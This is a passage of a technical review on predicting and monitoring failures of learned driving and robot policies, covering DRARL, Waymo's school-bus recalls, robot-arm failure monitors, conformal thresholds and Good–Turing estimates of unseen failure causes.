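DRARL uses a model trained on the policy's past experience to predict how other road users move. For each nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the road user's real position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions, DRARL treats the behaviour as *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model was fitted to. DRARL takes the first such moment as the start of the reason for the disengagement. For example, a pedestrian whom the model expected to give way may have sped up instead. If no road user's behaviour was out-of-distribution,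 DRARL classifies the disengagement as casual and discards it.

Zhou and colleagues studied 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt some of them in a simulator. They report that their method, DRARL, correctly identified 92.5% of casual takeovers and found no policy-related reason in 94.7% of cases caused by rubbish on the road that the perception system had missed.

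Zhou and colleagues simulated the casual takeovers by treating each of 2,400 frames of normal driving as if a driver had intervened. Drivers probably intervene more often when something looks slightly odd, which would make real casual takeovers harder to recognise. Neither test included genuine policy failures, so a method that discarded every intervention would have scored 100% on both.

When DRARL does find a reason, it builds a simulated version of the scene for retraining. Replaying the recording would be unrealistic because the other road users couldn't react when the policy did something different, so DRARL mixes two kinds of episode. In one, the unusual behaviour happens as recorded and the other road users react only afterwards. In the other, they react from the moment that behaviour would have begun, so it may not happen. The second kind is meant to keep the policy from becoming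 too cautious.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of an overtaking car cutting in. They trained on fewer than 5% of each type and tested on all of them. The car passed a case if it neither collided nor got stuck.

| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
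| Replaying the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Reason starts at a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

The policy hardly improved when the simulated scene began at the takeover itself, because by then it had already made its mistake. The results also show that a policy can learn from a handful of interventions to handle others of the same type.

However, DRARL's assumption excludes some important failures. If a policy drives badly while everyone else behaves normally, DRARL finds no reason for the takeover and discards the recording. This would probably happen if a car drove past a parked school bus while children were getting off, because the bus is standing still, as expected.

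### Waymo and stopped school buses

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop and wait. Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, sometimes drove on. The company identified a cause from recorded incidents and repaired it in November 2025, but more incidents followed.

Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its cars were already designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. The release reached most cars in mid-September, and the first known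 incident was on 22 September.

By this account, the failure occurred because a new prediction method interacted with an older feature that had not caused it before. A failure predictor fitted to Waymo's records from before the release would have had no example of this failure.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus near children getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

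Waymo linked the defect to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had a longer list of incidents, based on footage from cameras on its buses. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo about 19 incidents from the district's letter and asked whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools.

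On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026). This time the car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

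The car's behaviour in January was familiar, but the immediate cause seems to have been new. With the recalled software, the car drove on because it calculated that it was in the way, whereas in January it did so because a person gave it the wrong answer. Correcting the first problem could not have prevented the second. An engineer who grouped incidents only by what the car did would have put both in the same group and might have concluded that the November fix had failed.

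The Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Waymo reported "material improvement" since its software update in a statement carried by FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

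On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Reuters's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, and that the company says it has received no citations since March.

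The fix may have reduced the number of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost 51 more weeks passed before the new inquiry. If NHTSA's count covers the whole period, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come after the fix even if they had become 80% less frequent. School holidays and changes in fleet size would alter this estimate. But incidents did continue, and until NHTSA establishes their causes, nobody outside Waymo can tell how many came from the original defect.

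Some of Waymo's other recalls in 2026 were for a different kind of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed down but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Analyzing the school bus incidents would not have revealed this problem. Another recall that year covered cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy.

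In late November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two problems, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was entering closed freeway lanes, which closely resembles the earlier construction-zone failure. The other was failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. This looks much like the school bus failure, since the car stops and then moves too soon both times, but it could have a different cause.

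## Robot failure monitors trained with and without recorded failures

Kuhn's disengagement predictor works only for situations that resemble some in its log. Researchers who build failure monitors for robot arms face the same limit and disagree about how to handle it. Some train a monitor on hundreds of recorded failures from many tasks, hoping that it will also work on new tasks. Others train the monitor only on successful episodes, so that it raises an alarm when an episode stops looking like a success.

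Both groups mostly study policies that copy human demonstrations. Such a policy uses camera images and the robot's position to plan a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first few, and then the policy makes a new plan. A *vision-language-action model* is a large policy of this kind that also receives a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and can attempt many tasks, including some it was not trained on.

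### Reading failure from a policy's internal features

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a failure monitor for vision-language-action models. These policies succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones, so a monitor is most useful on tasks for which it has no recorded failures.

SAFE uses the policy's *features*, the numbers in its last layer before it turns them into movements. Gu and colleagues recorded these features while a policy attempted ten simulated tasks, then plotted them in two dimensions. Features from failing episodes clustered in one region, which they call the "failure zone", regardless of the task. In one episode, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

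The monitor is a small network that learns to distinguish the features of failed episodes from those of successful ones. It treats every step of a failed episode as a failure, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, and the other is an LSTM.

Gu and colleagues kept some tasks out of the monitor's training to see how much it depends on its record. The table gives the average AUROC over four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. The last two methods store features from past episodes and check whether a new episode is closer to the failures or the successes, each using a different distance measure.

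| Monitor | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, summed scores | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The four methods perform almost equally on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks SAFE loses three to five points and the Mahalanobis distance loses 13. A developer who tested only on seen tasks could not tell which method to trust on a new one.

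However, a monitor can have a high AUROC here without predicting any failures. The calculation uses the highest score in the whole episode, so an alarm after the pot has fallen counts as much as one before. Summed scores also grow with every step, which raises AUROC if failed episodes last longer than successful ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found that a different summed score distinguished failures mainly by episode length. SAFE's LSTM does about as well without summing, so length is unlikely to explain all of SAFE's success.

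### Raising the alarm before the failure

VLA-TuG, the monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is a *probe*, a small network that reads the features of a larger one. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes at or before the failure. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to mark when the mistake first became apparent in each failed episode or, if there was no single mistake, when a human operator would have taken over.

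VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed episode before the failure. After the robot drops a bowl, the features show what a dropped bowl looks like, which doesn't help predict the next drop.

Podolinsky and colleagues plot the share of failures caught in time against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of successes wrongly flagged. They report the area under this curve for false-alarm rates up to 40%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that flagged episodes at random from the start would score 20, because the share of failures it caught would equal its false-alarm rate. The table compares VLA-TuG with their own version of SAFE's LSTM.

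| What the test holds out | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of ten simulated tasks, policy A | 75.5 | 34.9 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Three of ten simulated tasks, policy B | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| 43 of 218 simulated tasks | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 64.7 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 47.0 |
| A whole skill, such as pushing buttons | 62.5 | 30.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
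| One of eight tasks on a real robot | 44.5 | 25.1 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

Both monitors do much worse on unseen tasks. VLA-TuG loses about 60% of its lead over random flagging on a new skill, and about 80% on a new task with a real robot. SAFE's small drop in AUROC had suggested that SAFE depended far less on its record of failures. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that failures look similar across tasks once they have happened, while the signs that come before them vary more from task to task.

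Training on the steps before the failure helped most on the least familiar tasks. When Podolinsky and colleagues labelled every step of a failed episode as a failure, as SAFE does, VLA-TuG's score on unseen skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6, which is hardly better than random flagging.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure from a list of ten, including handling the wrong object, failing to grasp the right one and getting stuck. Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest types before scoring, which left seven in the larger set of simulated tasks and five on the real robot. They averaged accuracy over the types so that common ones wouldn't dominate. In the new-skill test, the probe's first choice was right 34% of the time on seen tasks and 20% on unseen skills, compared with 14% for guessing. On the real robot, accuracy fell from 54% on seen tasks to 22% on unseen ones, compared with 20%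 for guessing.

The list is also fixed, so the probe can only classify a failure that nobody anticipated as one of the existing types or "other".

### Learning only what success looks like

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that failures are too varied to collect in advance. They watched one policy try to put a square on a peg. Sometimes the policy never picked up the square, sometimes the square slipped out early or late, and sometimes the square ended up on the peg at one of several wrong angles. A classifier trained on some of these failures might not recognise the others.

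Xu, Nguyen and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, which treats failure detection as out-of-distribution detection. It learns from successful episodes and scores each new moment by how unfamiliar it is. They compared several scores, and two did best in simulation.

*Random network distillation* uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful episodes. The second has not been trained on unfamiliar inputs, so the two networks' outputs tend to differ there, and the size of the difference is the score.

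The other score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful episodes into noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from the centre of that distribution, and it tends to be higher for unfamiliar observations than for ordinary ones.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it does not flag. Random flagging gives 50%. Using the best score in each setting, they report an average of about 75% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. A user would probably do somewhat worse, because they have to choose a score before knowing which works best.

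### Setting the alarm threshold from successful runs

An operator also needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. All the monitors described so far, and the other success-only ones below, can set it by *conformal prediction*, which limits the rate of false alarms using scores from successful runs. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Collect n successful runs, preferably ones that the monitor hasn't trained on, and note the highest score in each.
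2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, meaning the share of successful runs that may trigger an alarm.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position k as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose a robot has folded a towel successfully nine times, with highest scores of 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.60. If α is 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.48. The robot then folds a tenth towel successfully under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds 0.48 only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%.

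With α at 10%, the threshold rises to 0.60. With α at 5%, k is 10, but there is no tenth score, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs.

SAFE and FAIL-Detect change the threshold during the episode because the scores of successful runs also rise and fall as a task proceeds.

This guarantee does not limit missed failures. A monitor that scored runs at random would also satisfy it, while missing about 80% of failures in the towel example. To limit missed failures, the developer needs recorded failures. Podolinsky and colleagues use them to look for a threshold that meets two limits, such as at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time. Their method returned a threshold for this pair in seven of 14 runs and returned none in the rest.

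About 58% of the episodes in this experiment were failures, so they calculate that the two limits imply at least 71% of alarms are correct. For a policy that fails in 5% of episodes, the same limits would guarantee only that at least 8% are correct.

The guarantees also require new runs to come from the same conditions as the old ones. When Podolinsky and colleagues set the simple threshold to target 20% false alarms, VLA-TuG wrongly flagged 19% of successes on seen tasks and 37% on unseen tasks. Their two-sided method did better, but of the seven thresholds it gave, only five met the false-alarm limit on unseen tasks and only four met the detection limit.

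Monitors that train only on successes have the same weakness. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues set thresholds under familiar conditions, then gave the towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and the wiping robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some monitors then flagged every run, including the successful ones. The researchers point out that these successes were often slow and jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should have counted as failures. Even without recorded failures, such a monitor needs recorded successes that cover the conditions in which the robot will work.

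### Unusual but harmless situations

A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar situation, such as a towel of a new colour, so a monitor that reacts to anything unfamiliar will raise false alarms. Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, to avoid this by raising an alarm only when two signs of trouble appear at once.

The first sign is an unfamiliar observation, which FIPER measures by random network distillation on the policy's own encoding of the camera images and other inputs. The second is a wide scatter among the many plans that FIPER samples from the policy for the same observation. Some variety is normal, since a robot that has to stack three blocks can start with any of them. FIPER therefore measures the scatter by entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they spread over many different movements, instead of variance, which would be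 high in both cases.

FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window so that one odd moment doesn't set off an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both totals are above their thresholds. If the blocks are an unfamiliar size but the policy's plans still agree, the robot continues.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, some with altered objects or starting positions. They fitted and calibrated the monitor on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78% and ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. The best of the four existing methods they tried, logpZO, averaged 69%.

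FIPER reached its 78% balanced accuracy by catching 91% of failures while flagging 35% of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues had set the thresholds for nominal false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%. Their threshold limits alarms at each moment separately, and a long run has many chances to cross it, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. A proper conformal band gave the same balanced accuracy, with 72% of failures caught and 16% of successful runs flagged. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on the same five tasks, so FIPER would probably be less accurate on a new task.

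Requiring both signs made a large difference. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, with the same type of threshold, the monitor caught essentially every failure but also flagged 95% of successes.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, either of which can trigger the alarm. The first is the distance between the policy's current last-layer features and those it produces on its training data. The second is how much each new plan contradicts the part of the previous plan that the robot hasn't yet carried out, relative to the robot's speed. The first tends to do better when a robot keeps retrying the same action, and the second when its movements become jerky. Each catches failures that the other misses, so an alarm that required both would miss many of them.

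Across six real-world tasks and two policies, VLA-FAIL's AUPRC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. It needs only one plan at a time, so it adds about 2% or less to the policy's running time. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss failures in which both the features and the plans look normal. For example, a robot that stops halfway, or that puts away the wrong object because it did not follow the instruction, might not trigger either score. FIPER would probably miss such failures too, since the policy shows no uncertainty.

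### Monitors fitted to a few real failures

Simulated robots can fail thousands of times, but real failures take an operator's time and may damage equipment. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from very few real failures on two tasks. In the first, a robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and it failed 11 of 19 attempts. In the second, it had to stack two cups inside a third, and it failed 14 of 22 attempts.

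The monitor MIND breaks the policy's features into thousands of components, few of which are active at any moment. It names a component that is reliably active alongside something recognisable, such as the gripper holding a bowl, and checks the name on other episodes. It then learns how the named components behave in failures, including how long each stays active and how often it switches on and off.

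In simulation, MIND's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for the OpenVLA policy. On the real robot, it was 0.70 for the stove and 0.60 for the cups. Both confidence intervals included 0.5, the value for random scoring. The best of several variants reached 0.84 for the stove and 0.70 for the cups.

Ahmed and colleagues ran two tests of whether the robot's monitor had too few failures to learn from. They first refitted the simulated monitor on random samples as small as the robot's, with 11 or 14 failures and eight successes, and its median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They then refitted the robot's monitor on six, ten or 14 attempts, and its AUROC didn't rise as attempts were added.

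They conclude that the recordings of the real robot were too short. The operator stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after the failure began. The simulated robot kept going until the time limit, so 64% to 66% of the frames came after that point.

The first test is good evidence that a small sample can be enough for the final stage of fitting, though the simulated monitor kept the components and names it had learned from the full data. The second test is weaker evidence because results varied by about 0.1 between random samples, which could hide a modest improvement. The evidence for short recordings is indirect because real and simulated robots differ in other ways. A more direct test would cut the simulated recordings off two seconds after the failure and check whether AUROC falls as far.

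If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a developer can get more from each failure by letting the robot continue for longer, where that is safe. This would help a monitor recognise a failure in progress. It would help less with early warning, where Podolinsky and colleagues got better results by discarding everything after the failure.

The cup task also shows that a monitor can miss a whole group of failures. The best variant caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first. Ahmed and colleagues tested each attempt with a monitor fitted to all the others, so the monitor missed each first-cup failure even though its training data included the other three. They explain that these attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

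### Whether failures on one task help to predict failures on another

Gu and colleagues argue that a policy's features contain general information about success and failure, so a monitor can learn it from some tasks and use it on others. The failure zone and SAFE's results on unseen tasks support this. Gu and colleagues also object to treating every departure from past successes as a failure, because a general-purpose policy is supposed to attempt new tasks, which will look unfamiliar even when the policy is succeeding.

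The researchers who train only on successes reply that nobody can collect a representative set of failures. Römer and colleagues point to the vast range of possible failures in real environments. Seligmann and colleagues add that collecting failures is expensive and can be unsafe. They regard SAFE and FailSafe (which uses a vision-language model to reason about failures) as complementary to their own work but unsuitable for quickly detecting "potentially unknown failure modes".

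In Gu and colleagues' comparison, SAFE's AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.77 or 0.78, against 0.66 for random network distillation and 0.71 for logpZO. But they had changed the other two methods to learn from failures as well as successes, so the comparison doesn't show how SAFE would do against a monitor trained only on successes.

Podolinsky and colleagues provide a closer comparison with STAC, a score that Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). STAC measures how much successive sets of plans disagree. On the larger set of simulated tasks, its early-detection score was between 21 and 26 on seen tasks and between 21 and 29 on unseen ones, close to random flagging on both. The small gap is expected, because STAC learns nothing from past episodes. VLA-TuG's score fell far more on unseen tasks but was still between 39 and 47. On this evidence,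 recorded failures do help with new tasks, though much less than with familiar ones. However, STAC is only one success-only method, and the comparison didn't include FIPER or VLA-FAIL.

A new task can also produce familiar types of failure. A robot stacking cups for the first time can drop one, and the monitor's training data may already include many drops of other objects. None of these six studies holds out a whole type of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues come closest by holding out a skill, since a record without any button-pushing probably contains few failed button presses. But most other types, such as poor grasps and getting stuck, can still occur in both the training and test episodes.

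Every type of failure is new to a monitor trained only on successes, which is an advantage of that design. But the average accuracies reported for FAIL-Detect and FIPER combine all failure types, so a rare type that the monitor always misses could easily go unnoticed.

Testers would also have to decide what counts as a type of failure. Agia and colleagues look for two types, inconsistent plans, which STAC measures, and lack of progress on the task, which they detect with a vision-language model. Podolinsky and colleagues use ten more detailed types and have released 3,180 simulated episodes labeled with them. In the larger set of tasks, about 136 of the 1,258 failures involve dropping an object, knocking it over or pushing it away. A researcher could train a monitor without any of these failures and count how many it catches.

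## Why a log says little about kinds of failure it does not contain

Researchers can test a monitor or predictor on a held-out type of failure only if somebody has recorded failures of that type. A better model can't make up for missing recordings, because policies that produce exactly the same log can behave very differently in situations the log doesn't cover.

### Two policies with the same log

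Suppose policies P and Q both drive the simulated car and choose the same steering angle and throttle for every camera image in 10,000 logged drives. Given the same random numbers, they produce identical logs. But on a road that isn't in the log, where two stretches run side by side, P crashes and Q doesn't.

A procedure that fits a failure predictor to a log receives the same data for P and Q, so it returns the same predictor for both. Let s be the score that this predictor gives the new road. The correct score is 1 for P and 0 for Q, so the error is 1 − s for P and s for Q. These errors add up to 1 for any such procedure. A score of 0.5 has an error of 0.5 for both policies, while a score near 0 or 1 has a small error for one and a large error for the other. Logging more drives wouldn't reduce the total error as long as P and Q behave alike on them.

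Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if different values of it would produce the same data. The failure probability on an unlogged road is non-identifiable unless the tester assumes something that links it to logged roads. The predictor's score for an unlogged road therefore depends on both the log and that assumption, which is usually built into the type of model. A neural network and a polynomial can fit the same log equally well and still give different scores for the unlogged road.

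Strictly speaking, this argument applies to every unlogged road, even one with a bend of 15.3 degrees per unit when the log has the same road at 15.2. Failure predictors can still be useful, and Indago and DreamTest do find failures, but predictors work only where their assumptions are right. Accuracy on held-out episodes is evidence for those assumptions only on the kinds of road those episodes cover, and P and Q would pass such a check equally well.

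### When the assumptions hold

A common assumption is that a small change in the settings makes a small difference to the chance of failure. This is reasonable for many physical quantities; for example, a slightly tighter bend needs slightly more steering. This may be why DreamTest ranked unusually curved roads more accurately than unseen parking spots.

Failures also share causes. If the policy turns too late into tight left bends, it will probably do so on roads that are otherwise very different from those in the log. A predictor that has learned to associate tight left bends with failure can flag those roads too.

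Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes two ways a situation can fall outside a model's training data. A car's training data might form one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A damp road lies between the clusters, and a model might treat it as dry, as wet or as something in between. A frozen road lies far outside both, and the model may have no basis for a response. Koopman is writing about driving models, but the same is true of a predictor fitted to their failures.

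Smoothness can also fail without any unusual object in the scene. In another of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is instead a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, but they require different behaviour. A predictor whose log holds hundreds of safe stops at ordinary signs could easily score the scene with the worker as safe.

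### A guided test that misses one kind of failure

Suppose a policy always fails on two kinds of input, A and B. Kind A makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, and kind B makes up 1 in 10,000. The log contains many A failures and no B failures, so the predictor scores A at 0.81 and everything else, including B, at 0.0001. The tester accepts each input with a probability equal to the square root of its score, as in Uesato and colleagues' risk estimates.

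The average acceptance probability is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.0109. Each kind's share of the tests is its contribution to this average divided by the average.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Acceptance probability | Share of tests | Expected failures in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.1% | 0.9 | 8.3% | 83 |
| Kind B | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.009% | 0.09 |
| All others | 99.89% | 0.01 | 91.7% | 0 |

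With the predictor, the tester finds about 83 failures of the known kind, A, where random testing would find one. The predictor doesn't help the tester find failures of the unknown kind, B. The chance of finding no B failure is 91%, compared with 90% for random testing.

Guiding tests with the predictor can also make B harder to find than it is with random tests. If the predictor gives B a score of 0.00000001, the acceptance probability falls to 0.0001, and guided tests produce B about 100 times less often than random ones. The tester would need about 30,000 random tests or 3.3 million guided ones for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once.

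Uesato and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents typically overestimates the danger, which makes such extremely low scores less likely. But if it overestimates the danger of B and all the harmless inputs equally, the tester still encounters B no more often than with random testing. The tester does better only if the predictor scores B above most other inputs, and nothing in the log would cause it to do so.

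The risk estimate remains right on average in both cases. The true failure rate is 11 in 10,000, but a typical run gives 10 in 10,000 because it includes only A. With B at 0.0001, a single B failure counts as 100 failures and raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. With B at 0.00000001, about one run in 1,100 contains a B failure, and its estimate is roughly 100 times too high. The other runs give estimates about 9% too low. That small error comes from missing a whole kind of failure, which matters more once the developer has repaired A.

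### What was tried, noticed, labelled and repaired

A log can lack B by bad luck. More often, the way people create and use logs keeps certain kinds of failure out.

A failure can enter the log only if somebody runs the policy in a situation that causes it. In Uesato and colleagues' driving task, the training program was designed to choose difficult tracks. As a result, fewer than 20 of the logged tracks could occur in ordinary use, and the car hadn't failed on any of them. Replay therefore had no relevant failures to use, despite a full training log. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, notes that closed test tracks and simulators share this weakness, since each "only tests things you have thought of". Driving on public roads exposes the car to unexpected situations, but only those that occur in the places and seasons in which the company drives.

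Somebody also has to notice a failure for it to enter the log. A car that runs a stop sign on an empty street may finish its trip with nothing in the log marking the mistake. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's cars driving past. A failure could go unrecorded for a long time if no outside camera captures it and the car's own software treats it as correct driving.

Labeling can hide further failures. For example, DRARL discards a takeover in which only the policy behaved badly, and when the list of failure types is fixed, an unforeseen failure has to go into an existing category.

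Repair then changes the mix of remaining failures. In the example above, B causes one failure in 11. If the developer repairs 90% of the A failures, B causes half of the rest, and if the developer repairs all of them, B causes every remaining failure. The policy is now 11 times safer, but the old log contains no examples of its remaining failures. A predictor fitted to that log would still send 83 of every 1,000 tests to inputs that the policy now handles.

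Software engineers call a version of this the "pesticide paradox". Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) explain that a developer who fixes bugs until a system passes a set of tests has removed only the bugs those tests can find. Passing the same tests is then weak evidence about the remaining bugs, some of which may differ only subtly from the fixed ones.

A repair can also fail. In his essay on edge cases, Koopman cites the Austin school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that this has to do with training one network to do the whole driving task, which may make bad behavior hard to correct. If the developer marks such a failure as repaired and stops testing for it, the tests will miss a known kind of failure that still occurs on the road.

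### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

A log can't show which causes of failure are missing from it, but it can be used to estimate the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a company sorts 200 failures by cause and finds that 12 causes appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance, called the missing mass, is 12/200, or 6%.

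Of the 200 failures in the log, 12 are one-offs, so each has a cause that doesn't appear among the other 199. Each of these 12 would have been new to a log of the other 199 failures, and the next failure should be new about as often, or about 6% of the time.

The algebra is short. If cause i is behind a share pᵢ of all failures, the chance that it appears exactly once among n failures is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all causes and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

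Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

This is exactly the average missing mass after n − 1 failures, since (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) is the chance that cause i hasn't yet appeared. The missing mass after n failures is slightly smaller, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 failures.

The 6% is a share of failures, not of episodes. If the policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, the chance that the next episode brings a failure with a new cause is about 6 in a million. The 6% is also uncertain, because chance could easily have produced 6 or 18 one-offs instead of 12, which would have made it 3% or 9%. General guarantees are looser still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate in a theory of why language models state falsehoods. One term of its error bound is already about 15 percentage points for 200 observations at 95% confidence, and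 halving that term takes four times as many observations.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes that software companies use the same fraction to decide when a product is ready for release. The paper calls the fraction a conservative upper bound, but it is one only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. A company that wants a reliable upper bound has to add a margin for sampling error.

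The Good–Turing estimate is least reliable when the missing mass is very small. A cause behind 0.5% of failures has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 200. If it is missing and every other cause has appeared several times, no cause appears exactly once, so the estimate is wrongly zero. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to the true value without assumptions about how common the different causes are. Good–Turing achieves this when there are many rare causes whose frequencies follow a power law, but not when frequencies fall off quickly, as in a geometric distribution.

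Even a perfect estimate of the probability that a failure will have a new cause would not identify that cause. A company that learns that 6% of its failures will have new causes still does not know whether to test flooded roads, hand signals or something else.

### Software testing as the discovery of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the Good–Turing estimate to software testing by comparing a tester to an ecologist. An ecologist who catches insects in a rain forest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Each input to a program corresponds to an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the code, together with whether the program crashes.

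He ran a fuzzer called AFL on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found almost 5,000 paths but no crashes. The screen showed how long ago the fuzzer had found its latest path, but that number often changed by several orders of magnitude within a minute. The Good–Turing estimate was much steadier. 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, which put the chance below 1 in a million.

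An input that crashed the program would count as a new species, so this figure is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. A tester can therefore learn something about crashes before seeing any. A tester of a learned policy could likewise count kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of failure, as long as every failure would count as a new kind of behaviour.

Böhme states that these claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. An input outside that range cannot appear, so no count of one-offs can reflect it. The inputs a fuzzer tends to generate also differ from those people use. Similarly, an estimate based on roads from a simulator's generator applies only to the roads that generator produces, and one based on the failures Indago finds applies only to Indago's search.

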